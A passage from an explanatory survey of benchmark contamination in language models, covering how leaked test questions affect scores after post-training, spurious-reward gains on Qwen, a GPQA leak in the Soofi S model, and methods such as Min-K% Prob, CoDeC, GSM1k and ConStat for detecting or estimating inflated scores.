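Most people use models that have been through SFT and reinforcement learning, so a leak that has no effect on a base model might still matter after that training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with four open base models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 families. They continued pretraining two versions of each model on 25 billion tokens. One version's data was clean, and the other's included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens. They then gave both versions the same clean post-training on the benchmarks' separate training questions, using either SFT or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

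The contaminated versions' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in training, then fell until the gap between the two versions almost disappeared. After post-training, the gap returned. It was more than 2 points in every reported case but one, and reached 4 points for the smallest Qwen model. The leaked material had apparently become harder to recall but had not been erased, and practice on similar questions brought some of it back. This also makes the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues found less reassuring, because they measured it before any post-training.

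The size of this effect is uncertain. The formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% margin on each gap of nearly 4 points for GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and about 6 points for MBPP, which has 500. Most of the individual gaps could therefore be due to chance. The formula treats the two versions' results as independent, although both versions answered the same questions. This probably makes the margins too wide, but the formula also leaves out variation between training runs, which would widen them. The better evidence for an effect is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

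After SFT, the contaminated versions had an advantage only on the leaked tests, but after GRPO they also had a smaller advantage on two other tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO taught the models something more general from the leaked material, perhaps because the test questions were good training data and had exactly the same format as the evaluation prompts. GSMPlus is weak evidence for this because its creators made it by editing GSM8K questions, so a model could do better on it by remembering the originals, though HumanEval doesn't have that problem. The extra advantage on the leaked mathematics test increased with model size after SFT and decreased with it after GRPO, but a trend across four models could easily be due to chance.

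A leak during SFT has a bigger effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked answers from a stronger model. It averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean SFT. After both versions went through clean GRPO, the gap narrowed from 8.8 points to 5.0, partly because the clean version improved. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap narrowed from 7.4 points to 6.3.

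Wang and colleagues also tried leaking the test questions only during GRPO. Compared with clean GRPO, Qwen scored 0.8 points lower and Llama 2.2 points higher, which is probably noise, since two of the six tests have only 30 questions each. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about each attempt, far less than a worked answer, which gives the model a whole solution to imitate. However, these runs were short, and a long one could repeat the same questions many times.

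Post-training can also remove the effect of leaked test questions. In the MATH experiments, SFT on the benchmark's training problems could lower test scores because it overwrote memorized solutions. This seems to conflict with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, but their models had almost no visible advantage left for SFT to remove. The MATH result also makes it harder to tell whether post-training damages a model, because a score that falls after SFT may reflect a lost skill or only the loss of memorized answers.

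### Gains from random rewards

A leak can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model scored 49.4% before GRPO. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random, each with a 50% chance, added 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer added 24.1.

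A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also repeated two published methods that train with few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Many researchers had been testing new reinforcement learning methods mainly on Qwen, where almost any reward would have seemed to work.

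Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data was contaminated with test questions. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

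To test whether the leak explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not, as we'd expect if the gains on MATH-500 came from memorized problems. But long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways, so random rewards might have failed for another reason.

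AIME is a 15-question competition paper set twice a year, so each year has 30 problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training cutoff, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination would explain the difference, but 10 points is only about three problems.

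There are at least two other explanations, and neither requires memorized answers. One is that the model learned to handle the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well without the template as it did after the training. Much of the apparent gain may therefore be ability that the original test setup had hidden. Wu and colleagues attribute that ability to recall of the leaked problems, but learning the template would raise the score whether the model recalled the answers or worked them out.

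Shao and colleagues point instead to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code while solving problems, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. After training, even with useless rewards, the share with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a rise to 100% would have added 11.5. So this tendency could explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

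Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. A later version of *Spurious Rewards*, from 2026, attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% above or below the old value. Once a token's probability is above the upper limit, rewards that would raise it further have no effect, but those that would lower it still do, so random rewards push it down on average. Below the lower limit, they push it up. A token that starts at 50% can cross either limit, at 60% or 40%, and the pushes roughly cancel out. A token that starts at 85% can't cross the upper limit, which would be 102%, so on average it is only pushed up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, which could be a memorized answer or a useful habit.

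Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) dispute both the clipping explanation for gains from random rewards and the idea that those gains require contamination. They calculate that the clipping bias is too weak to serve as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't reliably improve them. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ. Llama is the better counterexample, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and may have been trained on the same leaked data. However, they tested mainly on MATH-500, and some of their models had been trained on the output of stronger models, which can also expose a model to test answers. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and coworkers, who found that random rewards don't consistently help and attributed the reported gains partly to flaws in the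 evaluation.

There is much stronger evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's training data than there is for how much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards the leak explains. For anyone testing a new reward, having a control matters more than knowing the cause. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a second copy of the model with useless rewards as a control. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did, and the 7.7-point difference is the fairer measure of what the correct answers contributed.

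### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

Questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, accidentally leaked into the training data of Soofi S, an open model that a German research consortium released in July 2026. By then, GPQA Diamond, the subset whose answers are hardest to dispute, had become too easy for the leading models, but it could still distinguish between smaller models like Soofi S. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%.

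According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S's developers meant to include reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks in its training data. GPQA has no training set, but the site that hosts it labels all its questions "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by label, so it included reworded GPQA test questions in English and German. People outside the project noticed them in the published training data.

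The developers had seen nothing unusual during training. Soofi S's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points. The leak probably contributed to the GPQA Diamond rise, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded tasks raised scores on the originals. But Soofi S also improved by 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so ordinary learning could account for much of the 11-point rise. Soofi S originally beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. That gap doesn't isolate the leak's effect either, because the two models' training data differed in many other ways.

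The consortium acknowledged the mistake, dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated every model's average. It reports that the rankings did not change and that a member company confirmed the model's performance on private questions. Project members also argued that outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public.

Critics had separately called Soofi S "overtrained", a term easily confused with "overfitted". They meant it had trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 recommended by the Chinchilla ratio. The developers replied that the ratio doesn't apply to this type of model, which uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. Training on that much text should dilute an early leak, but the GPQA questions came in the second of three training phases, after about 20 trillion tokens. The consortium has since released a corrected dataset and some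 intermediate versions of the model. With a suitable starting version, someone could repeat the later training without the leaked questions and measure how much they raised the score.

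## Detecting overfitting from training text and model probabilities

Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because they could search it. Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers have also built detectors that work from a model's probabilities or answers. These detectors are much less reliable than searching the data.

### Searching the training data

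The standard search splits a test question into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words or tokens, and checks how many of them occur anywhere in the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, use runs of 13 tokens and calculate a text's overlap as

$$\eta=\frac{|\{g\in G:\operatorname{count}(g)>0\}|}{|G|},$$

where $G$ is the set of 13-grams in the text and $\operatorname{count}(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the training data. They accept a text as unseen only if its overlap is below 20%. MIMIR, an older test set for detectors, used a threshold of 80%.

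A question of 40 tokens contains 28 runs of 13 consecutive tokens. If the training data includes a copy in which only the 20th token differs, 15 of those runs still match, so the overlap is 54%. The 20% threshold catches this copy and the 80% threshold misses it. If the 14th and 27th tokens both differ, only 2 runs match, the overlap is 7%, and both thresholds miss the copy. Checking every run is less likely to miss partial copies than OpenAI's check of GPT-4, which tried only three strings per question, but it still misses lightly reworded copies.

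The search can also wrongly flag texts that were not in the training data, because new texts share many phrases with old ones. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that every n-gram in a text can occur somewhere in the training data even if the text itself does not. When the *OLMo-Detect* team looked for unseen texts among arXiv papers and in a collection of mathematical proofs and code, no candidate fell below the 20% threshold. Some of the candidates may have been real copies, but technical writing also uses many stock phrases and standard notation.

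A search that accepts approximate matches can find reworded test questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that runs such searches across trillions of tokens, and lists 36 test questions that only the approximate search flagged. One of them matched a sentence explaining the difference between direct and alternating current, and the match was classified by hand as contamination in meaning. But that kind of sentence could come from any physics textbook, and a model that answers correctly after training on it has arguably just learned some physics.

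Searches can also compare whole passages by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues converted each passage in a sample of Olmo 3's training data into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then found the passages with embeddings closest to each test question's and had a language model judge a sample of these matches. Converting 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end processors. For ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, they found many exact duplicates and a few reworded ones. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. Without the language model's check, the search would have counted these as leaks.

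All these searches need the training data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, checked the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training data.

### Membership inference and Min-K% Prob

Membership inference is determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data without access to that data. Most methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. Pretraining on a text raises its probability, so a text the model predicts unusually well may have been in the training data. But a model also predicts simple or conventional text well, even if it never trained on it.

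Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this problem by looking only at the most surprising tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, and that training on the text makes those words less surprising. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

$$\text{Min-K\% Prob}(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

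where $M$ is the k% of tokens in the text $x$ with the lowest probabilities. They set k to 20, which worked best in a small trial. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the model trained on the text.

In this invented example, each word of a ten-word sentence is one token, so the score uses the two least likely tokens.

| Token | Probability if the sentence is unseen | Probability after training on it |
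|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| retired | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| locksmith | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| built | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| oldest | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| clock | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| our | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| town | 0.30 | 0.50 |

"Retired" and "locksmith" have the two lowest probabilities in both columns. For the unseen sentence, the score is the average of log 0.001 and log 0.01, which is −5.76. After training, it is the average of log 0.05 and log 0.02, which is −3.45. A threshold of −4.5 would separate the two cases.

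Suppose the unseen sentence had "teacher" instead of "locksmith", and the model gave "teacher" a probability of 0.10. The two lowest probabilities would be 0.01 and 0.02, and the score would be −4.26. The detector would flag the sentence even though the model had never trained on it. Changing one word raises the score by 1.5, which is most of the increase that training produces in this example.

Min-K% Prob works poorly on short questions because it has so few tokens to average. It averages two tokens from a ten-token question and 51 from a 256-token passage, so the passage's average is about a fifth as noisy if the tokens vary independently. Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested passages of 32 to 256 tokens and found that detection improved with length. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method also tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words,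 and many test questions are worded that way.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for a simpler method based on the probability of the whole text. But the training texts in this test were Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, and the unseen texts were similar articles from 2023 onward. The two groups differ in subjects and vocabulary, so the scores could partly reflect an article's age rather than whether the model was trained on it.

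### Tests on matched texts

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. One is that models assign higher probabilities to texts they trained on. They tested three of the assumptions by comparing texts from the training and test portions of the same sources. On pretraining data, the detectors performed close to chance, with average AUCs of about 0.49 to 0.53. Results on supervised fine-tuning data varied much more, and one method reached an AUC of 0.994 on a medical dataset. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, and developers often train on them more than once, so each text has more influence on the model.

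When the training texts and the unseen texts came from different sources, the AUC was high if the training texts came from the source that was easier to predict, and low if they came from the harder one. So a detector can seem to work well just because the training texts are easier to predict.

Removing overlapping texts from the unseen group can also make a detector look better than it is. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* reports that keeping only unseen texts with at most 20% overlap with the training data raised AUC from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia text and from 0.690 to 0.908 on GitHub code. Real unseen texts share phrases with the training data, so the lower figures better reflect how the detector would perform in practice.

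The most careful comparison so far is OLMo-Detect, from October 2026. It used the public training data of OLMo 2 and matched the training and unseen texts on vocabulary and length, and on date and quality where possible. A program that saw only the words in each text, without the model, could not tell the two groups apart. None of the 18 detectors had an average AUC above 0.68. The best method that needed no labelled examples, also one of the simplest, compares a text's probability with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. Min-K% Prob scored 0.66. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team also removed unseen texts with more than 20% overlap, and a check on vocabulary alone can't rule out differences in phrasing.

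A detector with an AUC of 0.68 is not much use for judging individual questions. If the scores for leaked and unseen questions follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions will catch only about 16% of leaked ones. On a 1,000-question test with 100 leaked questions, the detector would flag about 16 leaked questions and 45 unseen ones.

GSM8K is an exception. The five best detectors separated the GSM8K problems in OLMo 3's training data from unseen ones with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. These texts averaged about 209 tokens, so they weren't especially short. Other datasets written to teach or test mathematics were also easier to detect than web pages about mathematics. The number of copies doesn't explain the difference, because general web text with nine copies per item was harder to detect than a set based on MATH problems with an average of 1.5.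 Detectors may work well on some popular benchmarks, but users can't assume they will work on a new one without testing them on a model whose training data is public.

*OLMo-Detect* found that AUCs changed by as much as 0.42 when the texts were not matched, with some rising and others falling. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the whole-text probability method rose by 0.29, while that of the compression method fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for a poor match by assuming it always makes the detector look better.

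Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared methods that use only a model's written answers, including one they developed. All had AUCs of about 0.5.

### CoDeC and tests of whole datasets

A signal too weak to identify one question may still be useful when averaged over a whole benchmark. One method that works this way is CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It measures how the model's predictions change when the prompt includes another item from the same dataset:

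1. Take an item from the dataset and record the average log-probability that the model gives its tokens.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the dataset in front of it, and measure the same tokens again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second. A negative result means that the extra item made the model less confident.
4. Repeat this for every item. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence fell.

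In symbols, with $\Delta(x_i)$ for the change in confidence on item $x_i$ and $N$ for the number of items, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0].$$

An item counts towards contamination if its average log-probability falls (for example, from −0.9 to −1.0), but not if it rises (for example, from −2.1 to −1.8). If the log-probability falls for 850 of a dataset's 1,000 items, the dataset scores 85%.

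If the model hasn't seen the dataset before, the extra item usually helps it predict the next one by showing it the format, vocabulary and typical subjects. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these features, so the extra item helps less. It may even make the model's predictions worse by disrupting its recall of memorized text.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated the datasets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the compression method, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.757 for the model's plain prediction error. These AUCs are for classifying whole datasets, so they aren't comparable with the figures for individual texts. The test was also fairly easy, because the two groups of datasets differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. The training datasets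 were parts of large pretraining collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites.

Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because they changed only the training. When they trained models further on a chosen dataset, its CoDeC score rose above 90% every time. But after they trained a model on some MMLU questions, the score was also very high for MMLU questions they had held back. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a type of test as well as exposure to its questions. In the earlier household finance example, it might flag Birch, which had trained on similar exercises, as readily as Ash, which had trained on the benchmark questions themselves. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a model trained on the dataset. They treat scores above 80% as a warning, and advise comparing several models on the same dataset because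 some unseen datasets score as high as 60%.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models. One of the others, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several membership scores and uses a statistical test to check whether a suspect dataset looks more familiar to the model than a reference set the model has never trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is similar but generates a reference set for cases where no real one is available.

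The three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One test used four text collections, each with a portion that the models had trained on and a portion they hadn't. CoDeC flagged both portions as training data every time, so it was right half the time. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in only 12, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good text generator. With reference sets from a generator trained on far more text, it got 23 right.

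On OLMo 2, LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions. It also flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, though Zarzecki and colleagues report that OLMo 2 had not trained on either. The method compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions, which may differ in difficulty or style. The three methods tested got 12, 13 and 9 of the 18 cases right. OLMo 2 had trained on the suspect data in only three cases, so always answering "no" would have got 15 right. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of the training data.

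A negative result may also mean only that the test was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that an audit is likely to detect:

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $e$ is the difference between the detector's average scores on leaked and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on clean ones. The constant 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.66. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, such a detector could probably detect a leak of 10% of the questions. On the 30 problems from one year of AIME, about 69% would have to leak. If $e$ were only 0.1, about 68% of the questions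 would have to leak even on GSM8K.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes that the auditor knows the score on clean questions, and the sample sizes it gave failed in all nine of the researchers' direct tests. The researchers recommend simulating the actual audit instead. But the formula shows why "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak the test could have found.

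### Detection after reinforcement learning

Most detectors flag texts with unusually high probability, because pretraining and SFT directly raise the probability of the texts they train on. RLVR instead reinforces the model's own successful answers, so it doesn't train the model to reproduce the question or the published solution. A model could therefore improve a lot on a leaked question while the probability of the benchmark's text barely changed.

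Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. Reinforcement learning often makes a model settle on one way of solving a problem, and they expected this to be stronger for problems it had practised. Their method, Self-Critique, measures it through entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

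$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. If two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is 0.69. If their probabilities are 99% and 1%, it is 0.06. Low entropy by itself doesn't show that the model was trained on a problem, since reinforcement learning lowers entropy on other problems too.

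Self-Critique therefore has the model solve the problem twice. The tester records the model's most likely answer and the entropy at each token, then shows the model that answer, asks for a different solution, and records the entropies again. The score is the cosine similarity between the two entropy sequences, which measures how closely their patterns match, multiplied by the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's. A high score suggests that the model returned to the same line of reasoning even though the prompt asked for another.

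To test the method, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They added half the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 to a larger set of reinforcement learning problems and kept the other half out. They split two sets of artificial logic puzzles the same way; these puzzles could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the best existing method. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, the AUCs were 0.64 and 0.54. The gain of up to 30% reported in the paper's abstract is relative. In these two comparisons, the relative gain was 19%, or about 0.1 in AUC.

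That is too weak to identify individual leaked problems. The AIME results are also very noisy, because each year provides only 15 practised and 15 unpractised problems. The standard error on an AUC of 0.72 is about 0.09, so chance could explain much of the difference between methods. The method's consistent lead in average AUC across models and reinforcement learning algorithms is better evidence that it detects something.

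Self-Critique did not work on OLMo 2's real post-training data, where *OLMo-Detect* measured an average AUC of 0.47. That test was harder in two ways. Half of it used data from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without having it write new ones, so Self-Critique may not suit it. The rest included GSM8K problems, which were also in OLMo 2's training data before post-training. Tao and colleagues found that such earlier exposure interferes with their method. It worked better when they kept only the GSM8K questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. Developers often use popular problems at several stages, so a detector that works only on problems used at one stage will have limited use.

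Later training can also hide an earlier leak. Wang and colleagues leaked test questions during SFT, and several detectors could partly identify them at that stage. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, the detectors' results moved towards chance, but the leak still added about 5 points to Qwen's score. Extra SFT on clean data didn't hide the leak, so more training alone doesn't explain the change. When they trained finished reasoning models on leaked questions with worked answers, most detectors were near chance from the start. The models had become more confident on similar unseen questions as well as the leaked ones, which left little difference to detect. A clean result from one of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked if the model has been through reinforcement learning.

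### From exposure to inflated scores

Even a perfect detector would only show which questions a model had trained on. The number of points that those questions added to its score is

$$\text{inflation}=s\,(a_1-a_0),$$

where $s$ is the share of the test that leaked, $a_1$ is the model's accuracy on the leaked questions, and $a_0$ is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions leaked and the model gets 80% of those right. If it would have got 75% right anyway, the leak added 1.5 points to its overall score. If it would have got 40% right, the leak added 12. A perfect detector would find the same 300 questions in both cases.

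The experiments with deliberate leaks show that exposure to test questions is not a reliable sign of an inflated score. Bordt and colleagues inserted 12 copies of each question into the training data and found no detectable effect on scores once the model had trained on enough other text, though a search of the data would still have found every copy. In the MBPP experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded versions of half the tasks also raised the score on the other half, which a detector would have correctly reported as absent from the extra training data.

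Methods such as ConStat therefore try to estimate the inflation directly. Nobody can observe $a_0$ in a finished model, so these methods usually substitute the model's accuracy on equally hard questions that it has never trained on.

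## Detecting overfitting with new, altered and hidden questions

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can compare its score on a public test with its score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The drop in score is an estimate of how many points memorization added. This method needs only the model's answers, so it also works after reinforcement learning, when most detectors based on probabilities fail. The hard part is finding questions that are new to the model but no harder than the old ones.

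### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write the problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers cut another 170 to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers. This left 1,205 problems.

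Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. The overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

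These drops would be weak evidence of overfitting if GSM1k were harder than GSM8K. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems may be slightly easier. But with so few people, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could also be slightly harder. The Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems aren't much harder for models in general.

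The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because they could solve the problems without remembering them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for its largest model alone. If that explanation is right, a model can show no drop even though the test leaked into its training data. A model that would solve 95% of the problems without having seen them can gain at most 5 percentage points from memorization, so this comparison is of little use for today's leading models.

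OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on GSM8K's practice problems, yet the GPT models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Whatever GPT-4 learned from the practice problems therefore carried over to new ones. But GSM1k imitates GSM8K's style, so we can't use it to tell whether the skill also carries over to arithmetic posed in other ways.

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published later in 2024, alters old questions instead. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, although the strongest lost very little accuracy. In another version, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit being counted was small. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Birch, the invented model that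 had practised only on exercises that use every number given, would fail in the same way.

Templates can easily produce any number of questions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. It can also change the difficulty, since 17 × 6 is harder than 10 × 6. An irrelevant remark makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original, so the 65% drop reflects both overfitting and ordinary distraction.

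### How large a drop has to be

If a model answers $n$ independent questions and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or 4 points. The difference between the scores on two such tests has a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}$, or about 5.7 points. If a model scores 80% on the old test and 74% on the new one, its score has dropped by about one standard error, which often happens by chance. The table gives the figures for scores near 80% on two tests of equal size. The last column uses the usual 5% significance level.

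| Questions in each test | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 10.3 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 1,300 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points | 3 points |

GSM8K's test set and GSM1k each have about 1,300 questions or slightly fewer, so the 8-point drops are clearly more than noise, but a 2-point drop in a single model could be noise. Each test would need about 2,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point drop.

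Altered questions can measure a drop in accuracy more precisely than unrelated new ones, because each can be compared with its original. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original questions right and 74 of the reworded copies. If it failed the copies of eight questions it had got right, and passed the copies of two it had got wrong, the standard error of the drop is about 3.1 points. If those numbers were 20 and 14, the standard error is 5.8 points, no better than with unrelated questions. An evaluator therefore needs the result for each question as well as the totals. Extra versions of the same question add less precision than an equal number of independent questions would. The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic, for example, come from 100 originals, and a model that misunderstands one original may fail all 50 versions of it.

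Adding questions doesn't correct for unequal difficulty. If scores fall 3 points because the new test is harder, a larger sample only measures that drop more precisely, and the drop still looks exactly like one caused by memorization.

### ConStat and its reference models

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for difficulty by checking how other models do on the same two tests. It counts a model as contaminated if its score on a test is higher than its performance on similar questions would predict, judging by other models' results, whereas the usual definition is that the test questions were in the training data. A leak that doesn't affect the score therefore doesn't count, but choosing among versions of a model by their scores on the test can count, even if no question was in the training data.

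To apply the definition, an evaluator picks a reference test, such as a reworded version of the original, and gives both tests to a set of reference models. The next step is to find how the suspect model ranks among them on the reference test and look up the score that a model of the same rank gets on the original. The estimated inflation is

$$\delta=S_{D}(M)-H\big(S_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)\big),\qquad H=F_{D}^{-1}\circ F_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

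Here $S_D(M)$ and $S_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)$ are the suspect model's scores on the original and reference tests. $F_{\mathrm{ref}}$ turns a score on the reference test into a percentile among the reference models, and $F_D^{-1}$ turns that percentile into a score on the original test. In practice, ConStat fits a smooth curve through the reference models' scores. It then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to measure how much $\delta$ varies.

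In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 72% on the original test and 60% on the reference test. The original test is harder, and a typical model that scores 60% on the reference test would score only 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, while a direct comparison of the model's two scores would show a drop of only 12 points.

The reference test determines which kind of overfitting ConStat can find. The examples in the table come from slides by Dekoninck and colleagues, in which a model correctly answers "What is 5 + 5?"

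| Type of contamination | Reference test | What the model then gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same questions, reworded | Calculate 5 + 5 |
| Sample-specific | New questions of the same kind | What is 7 + 3? |
| Benchmark-specific | A different test of the same skill | What is 2 × 3? |

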